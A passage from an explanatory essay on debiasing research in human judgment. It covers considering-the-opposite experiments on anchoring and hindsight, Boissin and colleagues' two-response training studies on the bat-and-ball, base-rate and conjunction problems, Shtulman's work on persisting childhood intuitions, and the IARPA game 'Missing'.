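Barbara O'Brien's 2009 experiments on criminal investigation give clearer support. College students read the first half of a police file about a shooting, with weak circumstantial evidence against one man. Some of them then named the most likely culprit and explained their choice. The second half of the file added evidence against the man but also raised substantial doubts about his guilt. Students who had named a suspect remembered the facts as more consistent with the man's guilt than the other students did, and wanted to pursue more lines of investigation against him.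 In a second study, O'Brien asked some students to name a suspect and then explain why they might be wrong. These students were no more biased than those who had never named anyone, so the prompt seems to have undone the effect of committing to a theory early.

### Bringing the neglected evidence to mind

People who fail to criticise a study they like usually have the skill to do so. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and consequently judge them to be weaker. How much they think seems to depend on whether they like the conclusion. Considering the opposite makes them apply the same scrutiny to welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

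In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people are overconfident partly because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard evidence against it. When participants listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one, their calibration improved, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

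Anchoring is a harder test because most other remedies fail. In experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in 1996, anchors had just as much influence on people who knew about the effect and its direction, and a prize for the best estimate did not help either. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) suggests why. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks starts by testing whether it might cost about 40,000, which brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind. They are still thinking of those cars when they make their own estimate, so it is too high. Thinking for longer may only bring up more cars like these, while thinking about why 40,000 could be wrong should bring up cheaper ones too.

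They tested this on 60 men in the car trade, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter visited each of them with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said his girlfriend had dented it, and wondered whether it was worth repairing. He gave the car's age and mileage and mentioned that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks or, on other visits, about 5,000. He asked whether that was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. On half the visits, before asking what the car was worth, he also said that a friend disagreed with his price, and he asked for arguments against it.

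| Price the experimenter suggested | Average estimate without arguments | Average estimate after arguments against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Among people who valued cars for a living and could inspect the car, the arguments removed about two-thirds of the anchor's effect. Both groups' averages moved closer to 3,300 marks, which an independent expert thought a dealer would pay for the car. But the expert thought a dealer would charge 4,500 marks for it, and the high-anchor group's average moved further from that price.

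A mechanic who doesn't want to insult a customer's car may give a high estimate, and feel free to lower it once the customer asks for objections. Mussweiler and Strack argue that such politeness would not explain why estimates rose in the low-anchor group. They also found that in the high-anchor group, mechanics who gave more arguments tended to make lower estimates, though this correlation (−0.39) came from only 15 people and was not quite significant. In the low-anchor group, more arguments that the price was too low should have meant higher estimates, but the correlation was −0.23, which is in the wrong direction though also not significant. Mussweiler and Strack think the mechanics found the low price reasonable and so had little to say against it. On average they gave 1.33 arguments against the low price, compared with 2.67 against the high price.

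Another problem is that the friend in the story in effect gave the experts a second opinion that the price was wrong. This might have changed their estimates even if they hadn't thought of any arguments themselves.

A second experiment avoided both problems. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate, they said whether the true chance was above or below an anchor of 20% or 80%. They believed a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the anchor. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none.

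The arguments clearly shifted estimates, which averaged 0.51 standard deviations above the mean after arguments for the event and 0.46 below it after arguments against. But the arguments did not reliably change the gap between estimates with high and low anchors. The anchor and the arguments seem to have had separate effects that added together.

Considering the opposite adds a second influence against the anchor without removing the anchor's own effect, and this second influence may be too strong. Students who saw the high anchor of 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates (0.26 standard deviations below the mean) than those who saw 20% and argued for it (0.12 above). With ten students in each group, this could be chance, but Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that considering the opposite to correct a bias that isn't there can make an accurate judgment worse.

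Giving even one reason against an anchor can be enough to counter its influence. In an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, participants compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security numbers, then estimated that chance. The digits significantly affected the estimates of people who gave no reasons or gave a reason that fitted the anchor, but not the estimates of people who gave a reason against it.

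The same remedy works for hindsight bias. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's history and told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct. They then asked everyone what probability they would have given each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Those who first had to give a reason for every diagnosis were less likely to show hindsight bias. Once people know the correct diagnosis, the symptoms that fit it come to mind most easily, and looking for reasons for the other two helps them recall symptoms that fit those.

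### When counter-arguments are hard to find

Even if a few counter-arguments help, asking for more can increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it difficult, and their hindsight bias consistently increased, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways for things to go.

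This is a problem for anyone using the technique without an experimenter to set the number of objections. A conscientious person may keep looking until objections become hard to find, and then conclude that the first answer was right. Stopping after two or three would be safer but feels less thorough.

Giving people a list of alternatives may work less well than having them think of their own. Frenkel and Stark describe research by Derek Koehler in which people who came up with their own alternatives were less overconfident than people who evaluated the same alternatives supplied by someone else. People may have to work out how an alternative could come about before it seems like a real possibility.

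Results are mixed when people have a personal stake in a prediction. MBA students predicted their job offers and starting salaries much more accurately after listing reasons why their hopes might not come true. In other experiments, considering what could go wrong made people less optimistic about how others would do but not about how they would do themselves. In a 2010 study, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case going to trial and to estimate their chances of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those who also had to give reasons why they might fall short were no better calibrated.

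There is also some evidence that the direction of the arguments matters less than the theory implies. Jessica Wildermuth's 2008 dissertation studied criminal sentencing, with a sentencing range as the anchor. When the anchor was high, participants who gave more reasons chose milder sentences, whether the reasons supported or opposed the anchor. If people simply followed the evidence that came to mind, more reasons for a harsh sentence should have made their sentences harsher. Perhaps giving reasons of either kind made them more careful.

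### Trying harder without being told how

People might do equally well without a special technique if they cared enough about the answer. Frenkel and Stark describe a negotiation experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff in which everyone had a reason to be accurate. The experimenters assigned 98 MBA students to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a motorcycle accident. The students predicted what the judge had awarded, with a financial or grade incentive to come close, and then tried to reach a settlement within 30 minutes.

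Without further instructions, the two sides' predictions differed by more than $20,000 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When other students first had to think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, the predictions differed by less than $5,000, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. The study had only 49 pairs, so 4% is a single pair and the exact figure is unreliable, but the improvement is large. The incentive alone had not made the students consider the other side's case.

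The incentive in that experiment was modest. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested a much larger one. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks on four kinds of error: neglecting base rates, as in the problem of the technicians and the boxer; anchoring; failing to think through what would follow from a hypothetical event; and relying on intuition when it is misleading. Some students had no financial incentive, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn 100 times that, which was more than a month's income.

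With very high stakes, students took 40% longer to answer. Their performance improved very slightly or not at all, and the money didn't come close to removing the bias on any task. The largest gains came from relying less on intuition.

These results help to separate two explanations of why people answer too quickly. In the earlier example, a person with the inherited policy didn't stop to think because they treated the effort as equivalent to losing 40 cents, and thinking would earn them only 30 cents more on average. If a right answer is worth $100 instead of $1, thinking would earn an extra $30 on average, far more than 40 cents. People with that policy should therefore stop to think when the stakes are high, and their accuracy should rise from 60% to 90%. The students in Nairobi thought for longer without becoming much more accurate, so giving too much weight to effort cannot be the main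 cause of their errors.

Suppose instead that extra thought would raise their accuracy only from 60% to 61%. With $100 at stake, that gain is worth $1, still more than the extra time is worth to them, so they would take longer and make nearly all the same mistakes. They might have spent the time checking their arithmetic or thinking of more reasons for the answer they already had. Some may also have lacked the mindware. Nervousness about so much money could have offset part of the benefit too, although it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did so on all four tasks.

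On this account, motivation should help people who have a method for improving their answers with more effort. Mussweiler and Strack mention a 1983 experiment by Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund in which people showed less anchoring when they were more worried about how others would evaluate them. Participants chose between compound events, such as several things all happening or at least one of them happening. They could work out the answer from the separate probabilities, so extra effort could help. In most anchoring experiments, people estimate facts they don't know, such as the share of African countries that belong to the United Nations, and thinking harder won't supply those facts.

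The effect of telling people to reason logically also seems to depend on their cognitive capacity, because following the instruction takes working memory. Thompson (2018) cites a 2010 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in which such instructions increased accuracy only among people with high cognitive capacity.

Framing may be an exception to the rule that effort alone achieves little. In several experiments from the 1990s, by Kazuhisa Takemura and others, people who had to take more time or justify their choices were less influenced by the wording of a problem. But justifying a choice involves more than effort. To justify preferring a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients, people may have to work out that 400 will die, which is the other way to describe the same treatment.

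### Explaining the right answer

In 1999, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West took a more direct approach by showing people the reasoning behind the answer experts consider correct, to see whether they would adopt it. In one problem, one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of people without the disease. Participants had to estimate how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has AIDS.

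Among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is just under 2%. People who ignore how rare the disease is may say 95%. Stanovich and West found no strong tendency for people to move towards the correct answer after reading an explanation, either on this problem or on one about a witness who identified the colour of a taxi in a hit-and-run accident.

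They were testing an idea that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put forward in 1974. If people accept a rule more readily as they understand it better, those who broke it probably hadn't understood the problem. If better understanding makes no difference, the rule itself may not apply. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against changing their answers to the Allais problem, in which most people's choices between gambles conflict. The participants found the defence of the usual choices at least as convincing as the criticism and mostly kept their answers.

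Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, sees little evidence that the principle can settle disputes about which rules are rational, since a person can understand a rule and still reject it. In the AIDS problem, the arithmetic isn't controversial, so people who read an explanation and keep their answer may not have followed it. However, Stanovich and West's participants who gave answers above 90% had higher cognitive ability than those who gave answers below 10%, so a general lack of ability is not a good explanation.

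People can look for flaws in a written argument, and Edwards and Smith found that they do this when they dislike its conclusion. A prompt to consider the opposite requires them to come up with objections to their own view. They may find these objections harder to dismiss than someone else's, although none of these experiments compared the two methods directly.

### Starting without a prompt

In most of these experiments, the experimenter already knew that participants were likely to go wrong, decided when they should stop and think, chose a kind of thinking that suited the bias, and often told them how many arguments to find. The experiments therefore show that people can follow a better procedure when told to, but not that they will recognise for themselves when they need one.

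Mussweiler and Strack argue that considering the opposite is easier than correcting an estimate directly, because a person doesn't need to know how far off the estimate is. The person still needs to want an accurate answer and to be aware that something may be distorting their judgment. The mechanics presumably didn't know that the price a customer had mentioned was affecting them. If they hadn't heard about the sceptical friend, they would have had no particular reason to ask what was wrong with the price.

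People can't consider the opposite before every judgment, but institutions can prompt them to do it for important ones. Zenker (2018) points out that legal procedure sometimes incorporates debiasing techniques, and lists playing devil's advocate among those that suit legal decisions. In a trial, the opposing lawyer presents the other side even if the judge doesn't think to consider it.

There is some evidence that considering alternatives can carry over from one task to the next. Edward Hirt, Frank Kardes and Keith Markman reported in 2004 that people who had found it easy to generate alternatives on one task were also less biased on an unrelated one. This happened only among people with a low need for structure, who are comfortable with ambiguity. The transfer was over a very short time, and the first task may have prompted people to consider alternatives on the second.

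A study of lawyers gives a rough idea of what happens when people practise considering both sides for years. In 2008, Randall Kiser and colleagues examined more than 2,000 contested cases in California and counted how often a party turned down a settlement offer and then did no better at trial. In personal injury cases, plaintiffs made this error 53.2% of the time overall, but 45.2% of the time in cases involving lawyers who also worked as mediators. For defendants, the rate fell from 26.3% overall to 16.8% when mediators represented them. These lawyers had all had at least 30 hours of mediation training, and nobody reminded them to consider the other side. But they had chosen to become mediators and may have been more even-handed from the start. As Frenkel and Stark point out, clients also make the final decision on whether to settle, and some go to trial for reasons other than money.

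## Timed tests of whether training replaces an intuition or suppresses it

People who have learned to consider the opposite still have to remember to do it, which they wouldn't if the right answer came to mind first. After a lesson on the bat-and-ball problem, a person might still think of 10 cents and then correct it, or might think of 5 cents straight away. Both would be marked correct on a test that scores only the final answer.

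The difference matters in daily life because someone who still has to correct a wrong first answer needs time, attention and a reason to doubt it, and may give that answer when tired or in a hurry.

### How the two-response test works

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used a two-response test to find out what happens when people learn to solve bat-and-ball problems. Participants worked online and went through the same steps for each problem:

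1. They read an opening sentence for two seconds, for example that an office has 150 pens and pencils in total.
2. They saw a three-by-three grid containing four crosses for two seconds and tried to memorise it.
3. They saw the whole problem, which added that there are 100 more pens than pencils and asked for the number of pencils. They had eight seconds to type the first answer that came to mind.
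4. They rated their confidence and picked the grid they had memorised from a set of four.
5. They saw the problem again and gave a final answer, with no time limit and nothing to memorise.

The answer that comes to mind is 50, but the correct answer is 25. The eight-second deadline gives people about enough time to read the problem and type a number. Without a deadline, people who solve a bat-and-ball problem typically need more than 30 seconds. Remembering the crosses also ties up working memory. Boissin and colleagues discarded every trial on which someone missed the deadline or picked the wrong grid, since a person who forgot the crosses might have been working on the problem instead.

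If training teaches people to correct themselves, they should more often give a wrong first answer and a right final one. If it improves their intuition, they should more often get both answers right.

In half the bat-and-ball problems, the obvious answer was correct. For example, an office had 150 pens and pencils in total, and 100 of them were pens, so there were 50 pencils. In the trick version, the office had 100 more pens than pencils, which makes 50 wrong. People who were guessing or had learned to reject whatever came to mind would get many of the problems without the trick wrong.

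### A five-minute lesson on the bat and ball

The very short lesson explained why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right, without algebra or shortcuts such as "halve your first answer".

Boissin and colleagues first tried the lesson on 104 people who did not already know the answer. Only 21.2% solved the original problem. After reading the explanation, 68.3% solved a similar one about a banana and an apple. They then read a second explanation and had 6.5 seconds to answer a third problem. Of those who answered in time, 53.9% got it right. This was only a rough indication that their intuitions had changed, because the study had no control group, did not give people a grid to memorise and let them choose from four answers.

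Two controlled studies followed, each with 99 participants. About half the participants in each study received explanations after two or three practice problems, while the rest solved the same problems without them. After removing people who already knew the bat-and-ball problem, Boissin and colleagues analysed 84 participants in the first study and 90 in the second.

Trained people gave a right final answer on about half of the deceptive problems in the first study and just over 60% in the second. In both studies, when the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 84% of the time. Only about one trial in ten went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, which is the pattern the usual account of debiasing predicts.

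Deliberation still helped people learn. They had unlimited time with the explanations, and many corrected a wrong first answer on at least one problem before their first answers started coming out right.

The lesson was also too short to teach anyone algebra from scratch. Boissin and colleagues conclude that most people already had the knowledge they needed but weren't applying it. But people have no personal reason to defend the answer "10 cents," so they might find a stereotype harder to give up.

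### Base rates and stereotypes

In 2022, Boissin and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of experiment on two problems that involve stereotypes. One was like the problem of the technicians and the boxers. A group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and "Person K", drawn at random, is brave. Participants had three seconds to say whether he was more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. The explanation was that firemen may in general be braver than businessmen, but some businessmen are brave too, and the group contained far more businessmen.

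The other problem tested the conjunction fallacy. Emery is 30, has studied robotics and likes AI. Is he more likely to be a cashier, or a cashier and a computer hacker? Every cashier who hacks computers is also a cashier, so the second description can't be more likely, even though it sounds more like Emery. Participants had five seconds to choose from four options, two of which were fillers.

The table shows how often people answered the deceptive problems correctly before and after the lesson or, in the control groups, before and after practice alone. It includes the two bat-and-ball studies.

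| Problem | Trained, fast answer | Control, fast answer | Trained, final answer | Control, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, first study | 11% → 41% | 12% → 23% | 14% → 48% | 17% → 27% |
| Bat and ball, second study | 8% → 54% | 5% → 11% | 15% → 63% | 6% → 12% |
| Base rates | 27% → 75% | 40% → 46% | 54% → 86% | 60% → 70% |
| Conjunctions | 16% → 60% | 15% → 18% | 5% → 63% | 10% → 14% |

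On the base-rate problems, fast answers improved more than final ones. Before the lesson, many people first chose the fireman and then corrected themselves. Nearly half of those who improved had usually done this, and afterwards they usually gave the right answer immediately, without having to override a wrong one.

Some of the fast answers to the conjunction problems were probably lucky. Before training, people were right more often in five seconds than with unlimited time, which makes little sense if they were reasoning. Two of the four options counted as correct, so a hurried guess had a fair chance of being right. Luck can't explain the effect of the lesson, because the control group faced the same options and barely improved.

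Stereotypes did not greatly hinder the training. But they were mild stereotypes about strangers in a quiz, and Boissin and colleagues caution that prejudices in hiring or beliefs about vaccines might be much harder to change.

### Problems the lesson did not cover

Before and after the training, participants also gave a fast and a final answer to other kinds of problems. Some had a tempting wrong answer. One asked what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Another asked how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if 4 carpenters make 4 chairs in 4 hours. The answer is still 4 hours.

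Other problems were neutral, with no tempting answer, such as a simple sum about forks and knives or a base-rate problem in which the description gave no clue. If training had made people more careful in general, they should have improved more than the control group, at least on the problems with a tempting answer.

The table gives the p-value for each comparison between the two groups' gains. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the training had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

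| Training | Untrained problems | p, fast answers | p, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, first study | Race and carpenters | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Bat and ball, second study | Race and carpenters | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Bat and ball, first study | Neutral sums | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Bat and ball, second study | Neutral sums | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Base rates | Race and conjunctions | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Base rates | Neutral base rates | 0.38 | 0.57 |
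| Conjunctions | Race and base rates | 0.91 | 0.50 |

None of the 14 comparisons shows transfer to untrained problems. Each person solved only a few of these problems before and after the lesson, in some cases one of each kind, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit. They would probably have detected a benefit close to the gains on the trained problems, which were 30 points or more.

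The failure to transfer between conjunctions and base rates is especially informative because both lessons taught people not to rely on a description that fits a stereotype, and the test came minutes later on the same website. People who had just learned to resist the idea of Emery the hacker were no better at resisting a similar stereotype about someone drawn from a group of 996 women and 4 men.

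The training carried over to a variant of the bat-and-ball problem. Suppose a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer for one ball is 60 cents, and someone who has only learned to halve it will say 30, but the right answer is 15. Trained people's final answers improved by 27 points, compared with 8 in the control group, and their fast answers improved by 23 points, compared with 6. At least some of them had therefore understood how the problem works. But the gains were only a little over half those on the standard version, so others had probably learned something narrower.

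The participants resemble the agent in the four-agent example with a retrained intuition and an unchanged deliberation policy. They were right more often on one type of problem, but no better at noticing when another type needed deliberation. They also still did well on the ordinary problems, so they hadn't started to distrust every obvious answer.

Boissin and colleagues suggest that this narrowness may be unavoidable if an intuition links one type of problem to one way of solving it. They also note that their lessons omitted methods known to help transfer, such as comparing analogous problems. Since each lesson takes less than five minutes, they propose giving people a set of them. That could work for errors psychologists have already identified, but it wouldn't prepare people for trick questions of a kind nobody had thought to include.

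### Two months later

Boissin and colleagues tested the trained participants on new problems two months later, before giving any reminder. The table shows how much of the original gain remained.

| Problem | People retested | Fast answers right: before, just after, two months later | Share retained | Final answers right: before, just after, two months later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
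| Bat and ball | 34 of 47 | 6%, 58%, 40% | 65% | 12%, 66%, 52% | 72% |
| Base rates | 34 of 50 | 28%, 77%, 59% | 63% | 53%, 87%, 81% | 81% |
| Conjunctions | 41 of 46 | 14%, 63%, 43% | 59% | 5%, 63%, 34% | 51% |

This is impressive for a five-minute lesson. The people who came back had not started out better than the rest, so the results don't simply reflect who chose to return. However, nobody retested the control groups. Practice alone had made their final answers on base-rate problems about 11 points more accurate in the first session, so it may explain some of the lasting gain on those problems.

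Wrong first answers also came back in the retests. Two months later, people whom the lesson had helped gave a wrong first answer on 51% of bat-and-ball trials, 41% of base-rate trials and 39% of conjunction trials. The base-rate problems had only two options, so a wrong first answer meant a return to the stereotype. People usually then corrected themselves on those problems, which explains why their final answers held up so much better than their fast ones. The lesson had given them a better intuition and some ability to override the old one when the new one faded.

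### People who stay biased

A single lesson didn't work for everyone. After training, 44% and 32% of people in the two bat-and-ball studies still got the problems wrong, as did 12% of people trained on base-rate problems and 35% of those trained on conjunction problems.

Practice without an explanation helps even fewer people. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 standard and control versions of the bat-and-ball problem without telling them the answer. Most stayed biased throughout. The few who worked out the solution then typically gave the right answer as their first hunch, much like people who had received the lesson.

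Some people who still answered wrongly after the lesson had begun to doubt their answers. Before the lesson in the second bat-and-ball study, the training group was 5 percentage points less confident in its wrong fast answers than in right answers to ordinary problems. Afterward, the gap was 30 points. In the control group, the gap grew only from 5 to 12 points. In terms of Stanovich's three requirements, the trained people were detecting a problem that they couldn't yet solve. But the effect was not significant in the first study or with base-rate problems, and there was no sign of it with conjunction problems.

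The lesson may also have worked best for people who already had doubts. Before base-rate training, those who later improved were 17 points less confident in their wrong final answers than in right answers to ordinary problems, while those who stayed biased were equally confident in both. This fits the idea that a half-learned rule makes people uneasy before they can use it to solve the problem. But the conjunction experiment suggested the opposite, perhaps because none of its options matched the description well, which left people unsure.

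A second lesson may help many of the people who didn't learn from the first, if it comes soon enough. In *Boosting debiasing* (2024), Nina Franiatte and colleagues trained 120 adults on all three types of problem, twice within a week. After the first session, most gave right answers at the intuitive stage, and after the second, almost the whole sample had benefited. The effects persisted when they repeated the training two months later. But when Boissin and colleagues gave a second lesson two months after the first, it did little for people who had failed to learn about base rates or conjunctions the first time. The shorter gap might explain the difference, though nobody has compared the two schedules directly.

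The basic result also holds in French. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, gave French versions of the three lessons to 70 people and compared them with 77 controls. The trained group's fast answers rose from 38% to 83% correct and its final answers from 52% to 84%, while controls gained 6 points on fast answers and 1 point on final answers. After training, 16% of the trained group remained biased, compared with 56% of controls. Nearly two-thirds of the sample had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, but excluding those people didn't change the conclusions. Almost all participants had university degrees, so the study provides little evidence about people with less schooling.

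The abstract of *Debiased thinking, fast and slow*, a UQAM lecture in May 2026, cites the 2021 and 2024 training studies as recent evidence in the wider debate about dual-process theory.

### Scientists and their childhood theories

Science education offers a much longer test of whether new ideas replace old ones. Children form their own theories about nature before they study it, and tend to think that the sun moves around the earth, that air is empty space and that plants are not alive. Adults who have corrected these ideas have had years of lessons, and some have spent whole careers in science.

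In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), Shtulman and Valcarcel asked what happens to people's intuitive theories after they learn scientific ones, and they developed the idea in a paper the following year. Scientific American reported that in their experiment, 150 college students judged 200 statements as quickly as they could. Some statements agreed with both science and intuition, such as that the moon orbits the earth. Others agreed only with science, such as that the earth orbits the sun. Students were slower and less accurate on the second kind. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" the first intuition.

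The conflict between intuition and science seems to last. Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 adults averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging 65. They report that childhood theories in ten fields, from astronomy to genetics, persist more than four decades after people learn the science that contradicts them. Science professors also show the delay, though they are more accurate than other people.

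A delay alone doesn't prove that an old theory is still active. People take longer to confirm that a goose is a bird than that a robin is, though presumably few of them believed that geese were not birds. A goose is a less typical bird, and air may be a less typical example of something that has weight than a brick is. But typicality doesn't easily explain some mistakes. Under time pressure, college students have classified rivers and aeroplanes as alive, a mistake young children make about things that move.

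*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) describes two other kinds of evidence. When people answer counterintuitive questions correctly, brain scans show more activity in areas linked to noticing errors and suppressing responses. People with Alzheimer's disease, which weakens the ability to suppress responses, fall back on childhood theories even when they have plenty of time. The disease also destroys knowledge, so they may have lost the scientific idea. Even if they did, they must have either kept the childhood theory or rebuilt it from what they can see.

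Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston studied a different habit, explaining nature in terms of purposes, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). An example is the claim that the earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. According to Bostonia's *The Natural Design Default* (2013), they asked 80 scientists at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT to judge whether explanations of natural events were true, one group quickly and the other with no time limit. The group that had to answer quickly accepted more purpose-based explanations, although physical scientists explicitly reject such explanations in their work.

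The Psychologist reports that humanities academics showed the same tendency. They accepted fewer of these explanations than college students did, and no more than the scientists did. Education in general therefore seems to help, but training in physical science had no measurable additional effect.

These scientists may not have been experts on the statements they judged. Shtulman and Young point out that a physicist who works on string theory may think about the origins of moss or ozone no more often than anyone else. That makes the results less surprising, because Boissin's participants had practised exactly the type of problem on the test, while a string theorist judging a claim about moss is in effect being tested on whether training transfers to another subject.

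To get around this problem, Shtulman and Young trained people on the ideas they would be tested on. In their second study, 138 students judged statements about life and matter before and after a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. The researchers reasoned that if the tutorial led students straight to the scientific idea, students should become both more accurate and faster. If the intuitive idea still came to mind and students had only become better at rejecting it, their accuracy should improve but their speed might not. The tutorial made students more accurate on counterintuitive statements but no faster.

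### Fears that come back

Research on fear shows that a response can stop appearing without being erased. A rat learns to fear a tone because an electric shock follows it. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock until the rat stops reacting, a procedure called extinction.

If extinction happens in a different chamber from the one where the rat received the shocks, the fear usually returns when the rat goes back to the first chamber. Mark Bouton and his colleagues have studied this effect, known as renewal, since the late 1970s. An extinguished response can also return after a delay, even in the same place, as Ivan Pavlov found when he studied salivation in dogs. A few shocks without the tone can also bring back an extinguished fear.

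The usual explanation is that the rat keeps what it first learned and, during extinction, also learns that the tone is safe. The second lesson depends more on the surroundings and fades more easily. Someone who watched the rat only in the extinction chamber couldn't tell that the first lesson was still there.

A rat's fear of a tone is only loosely comparable to a reasoning error. The fear is a stored association, but a person who answers "10 cents" works it out from the numbers in the problem. If they forget the lesson, they can make the same mistake again even if they kept no trace of the old answer. A stereotype about firemen is closer to the rat's fear, because it stays in memory between problems.

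### How both sets of results can be true

The two-response test records which answer a person gives within a few seconds. Shtulman's tests also measure how long the person takes to give it. A trained person might need four seconds to read a problem and type the correct answer, and the old intuition might delay them by another half second. They would still meet an eight-second deadline, so Boissin and colleagues would count their first answer as right. In a test of reaction times, that half-second delay would be a large effect.

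Boissin and colleagues suggest that a problem can trigger two intuitions at once, one based on a stereotype and one on a logical rule, and that training strengthens the logical one until people usually follow it. They don't claim that the stereotyped intuition disappears. The base-rate lesson even included the statement that firemen may be braver than businessmen. It gave people a reason not to base their answer on the stereotype, without giving them a reason to abandon it.

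Training therefore seems to do more than teach people to correct themselves slowly, but it doesn't seem to erase their old response. A direct test would use only the problems that trained people get right, and compare those where the stereotype and the base rate conflict with those where they agree. If the stereotype still competes with the base rate, people should be slower or less confident when the two conflict. Boissin and colleagues compared confidence in this way only for conflict problems that people got wrong, so the results don't cover people who had learned to answer correctly. They found no clear change in response times after bat-and-ball training, but most of the times recorded before training were for quick wrong answers, so that comparison can't settle the question either.

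Base-rate problems would suit this test better than the bat and ball. Researchers can turn a deceptive base-rate problem into an ordinary one by swapping the two numbers, which leaves the reading and the reasoning almost the same. The ordinary version of the bat and ball needs less arithmetic, so people would solve it faster even if they felt no pull toward a wrong answer on the deceptive version. If trained people took longer on deceptive base-rate problems than on ordinary ones, that would be good evidence that the intuition had survived training. If they took no longer, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might apply a well-practised rule before the stereotype had any measurable effect.

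Another test would change the surroundings, as Bouton did with rats. All the retests used the same kind of online quiz as the lesson, and the format may have reminded people what to do. Researchers could instead teach the base-rate rule in a quiz and test it weeks later in a task that looked like ordinary work, such as judging which department an anonymous complaint came from. Researchers would need to record both a fast and a final answer. If people first gave the stereotyped answer and then applied the rule, they would still know the rule, but their old intuition would have returned. People who got both answers wrong might have forgotten the rule or failed to see that it applied. To find out which, researchers would then have to give them a problem in the original format.

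In all three experiments, the gains in fast answers had shrunk by more than a third after two months. If untrained people took the same tests, a retest after a year or two could show whether that decline levels off or whether most people eventually return to the answers they gave before training.

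## Single training sessions tested days to months later

The five-minute lessons on the bat and ball, base rates and conjunctions each dealt with one type of problem. Other researchers have tried to reduce several biases in a single session lasting half an hour to three hours, and some retested people weeks or months later.

### Four levels of training

Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed the early attempts to reduce hindsight bias and overconfidence. He distinguished four levels of training. Applied to overconfidence, they would look like this:

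1. Warn people that the bias exists.
2. Tell them its direction, in this case that their confidence is usually too high.
3. Give them feedback on their own answers, for example that they were right only 70% of the time when they felt 90% sure.
4. Give them extended training, with repeated feedback, coaching and strategies for avoiding the error.

His conclusion was mostly discouraging. The first two levels give people information but no practice in using it, and such information did not help in the anchoring experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues.

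Feedback worked better in at least one case. Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, and after each session told them how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. The match improved, but almost entirely right after the first round of feedback. This suggests that people had simply adjusted the numbers they reported, for example by saying 75% instead of 90%, which can improve calibration without improving knowledge or reasoning.

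Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on another of Fischhoff's distinctions, between faults in the person and faults in the task. Researchers who blame the person treat the situation as more or less fixed and offer training, knowledge or tools. This is a natural approach for an intelligence agency, which has little control over the evidence it receives.

### A search for a missing neighbour

A 2005 report to the US president concluded that some intelligence analysts had been so sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they disregarded contrary evidence. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later funded a programme called Sirius to train people against six biases that affect intelligence analysis: confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error, the bias blind spot, anchoring, representativeness and projection. Several teams built "serious games", video games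 designed to teach.

*Missing* (Symborski, Barton and colleagues, 2014) describes one of these games in detail. In the game, Terry Hughes, a sociable woman whom everyone knows, has been silent for a day. Her brother asks the player, her neighbour, to search her apartment. An opening video leads the player to suspect foul play.

Some objects in the apartment fit that suspicion, such as a red smear on the refrigerator. Others suggest that Terry planned to leave, such as a gap in a row of suitcases, and some are neutral, such as dry cleaning on a doorknob. The game records which objects the player examines. A player who focuses on the smear and ignores the missing suitcase shows confirmation bias.

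Other scenes test for the fundamental attribution error. A character named Stephanie sounds abrupt and vague on the phone, and someone then asks the player whether she is an evasive person. A player who says yes attributes her behaviour to her personality, although her situation might explain it.

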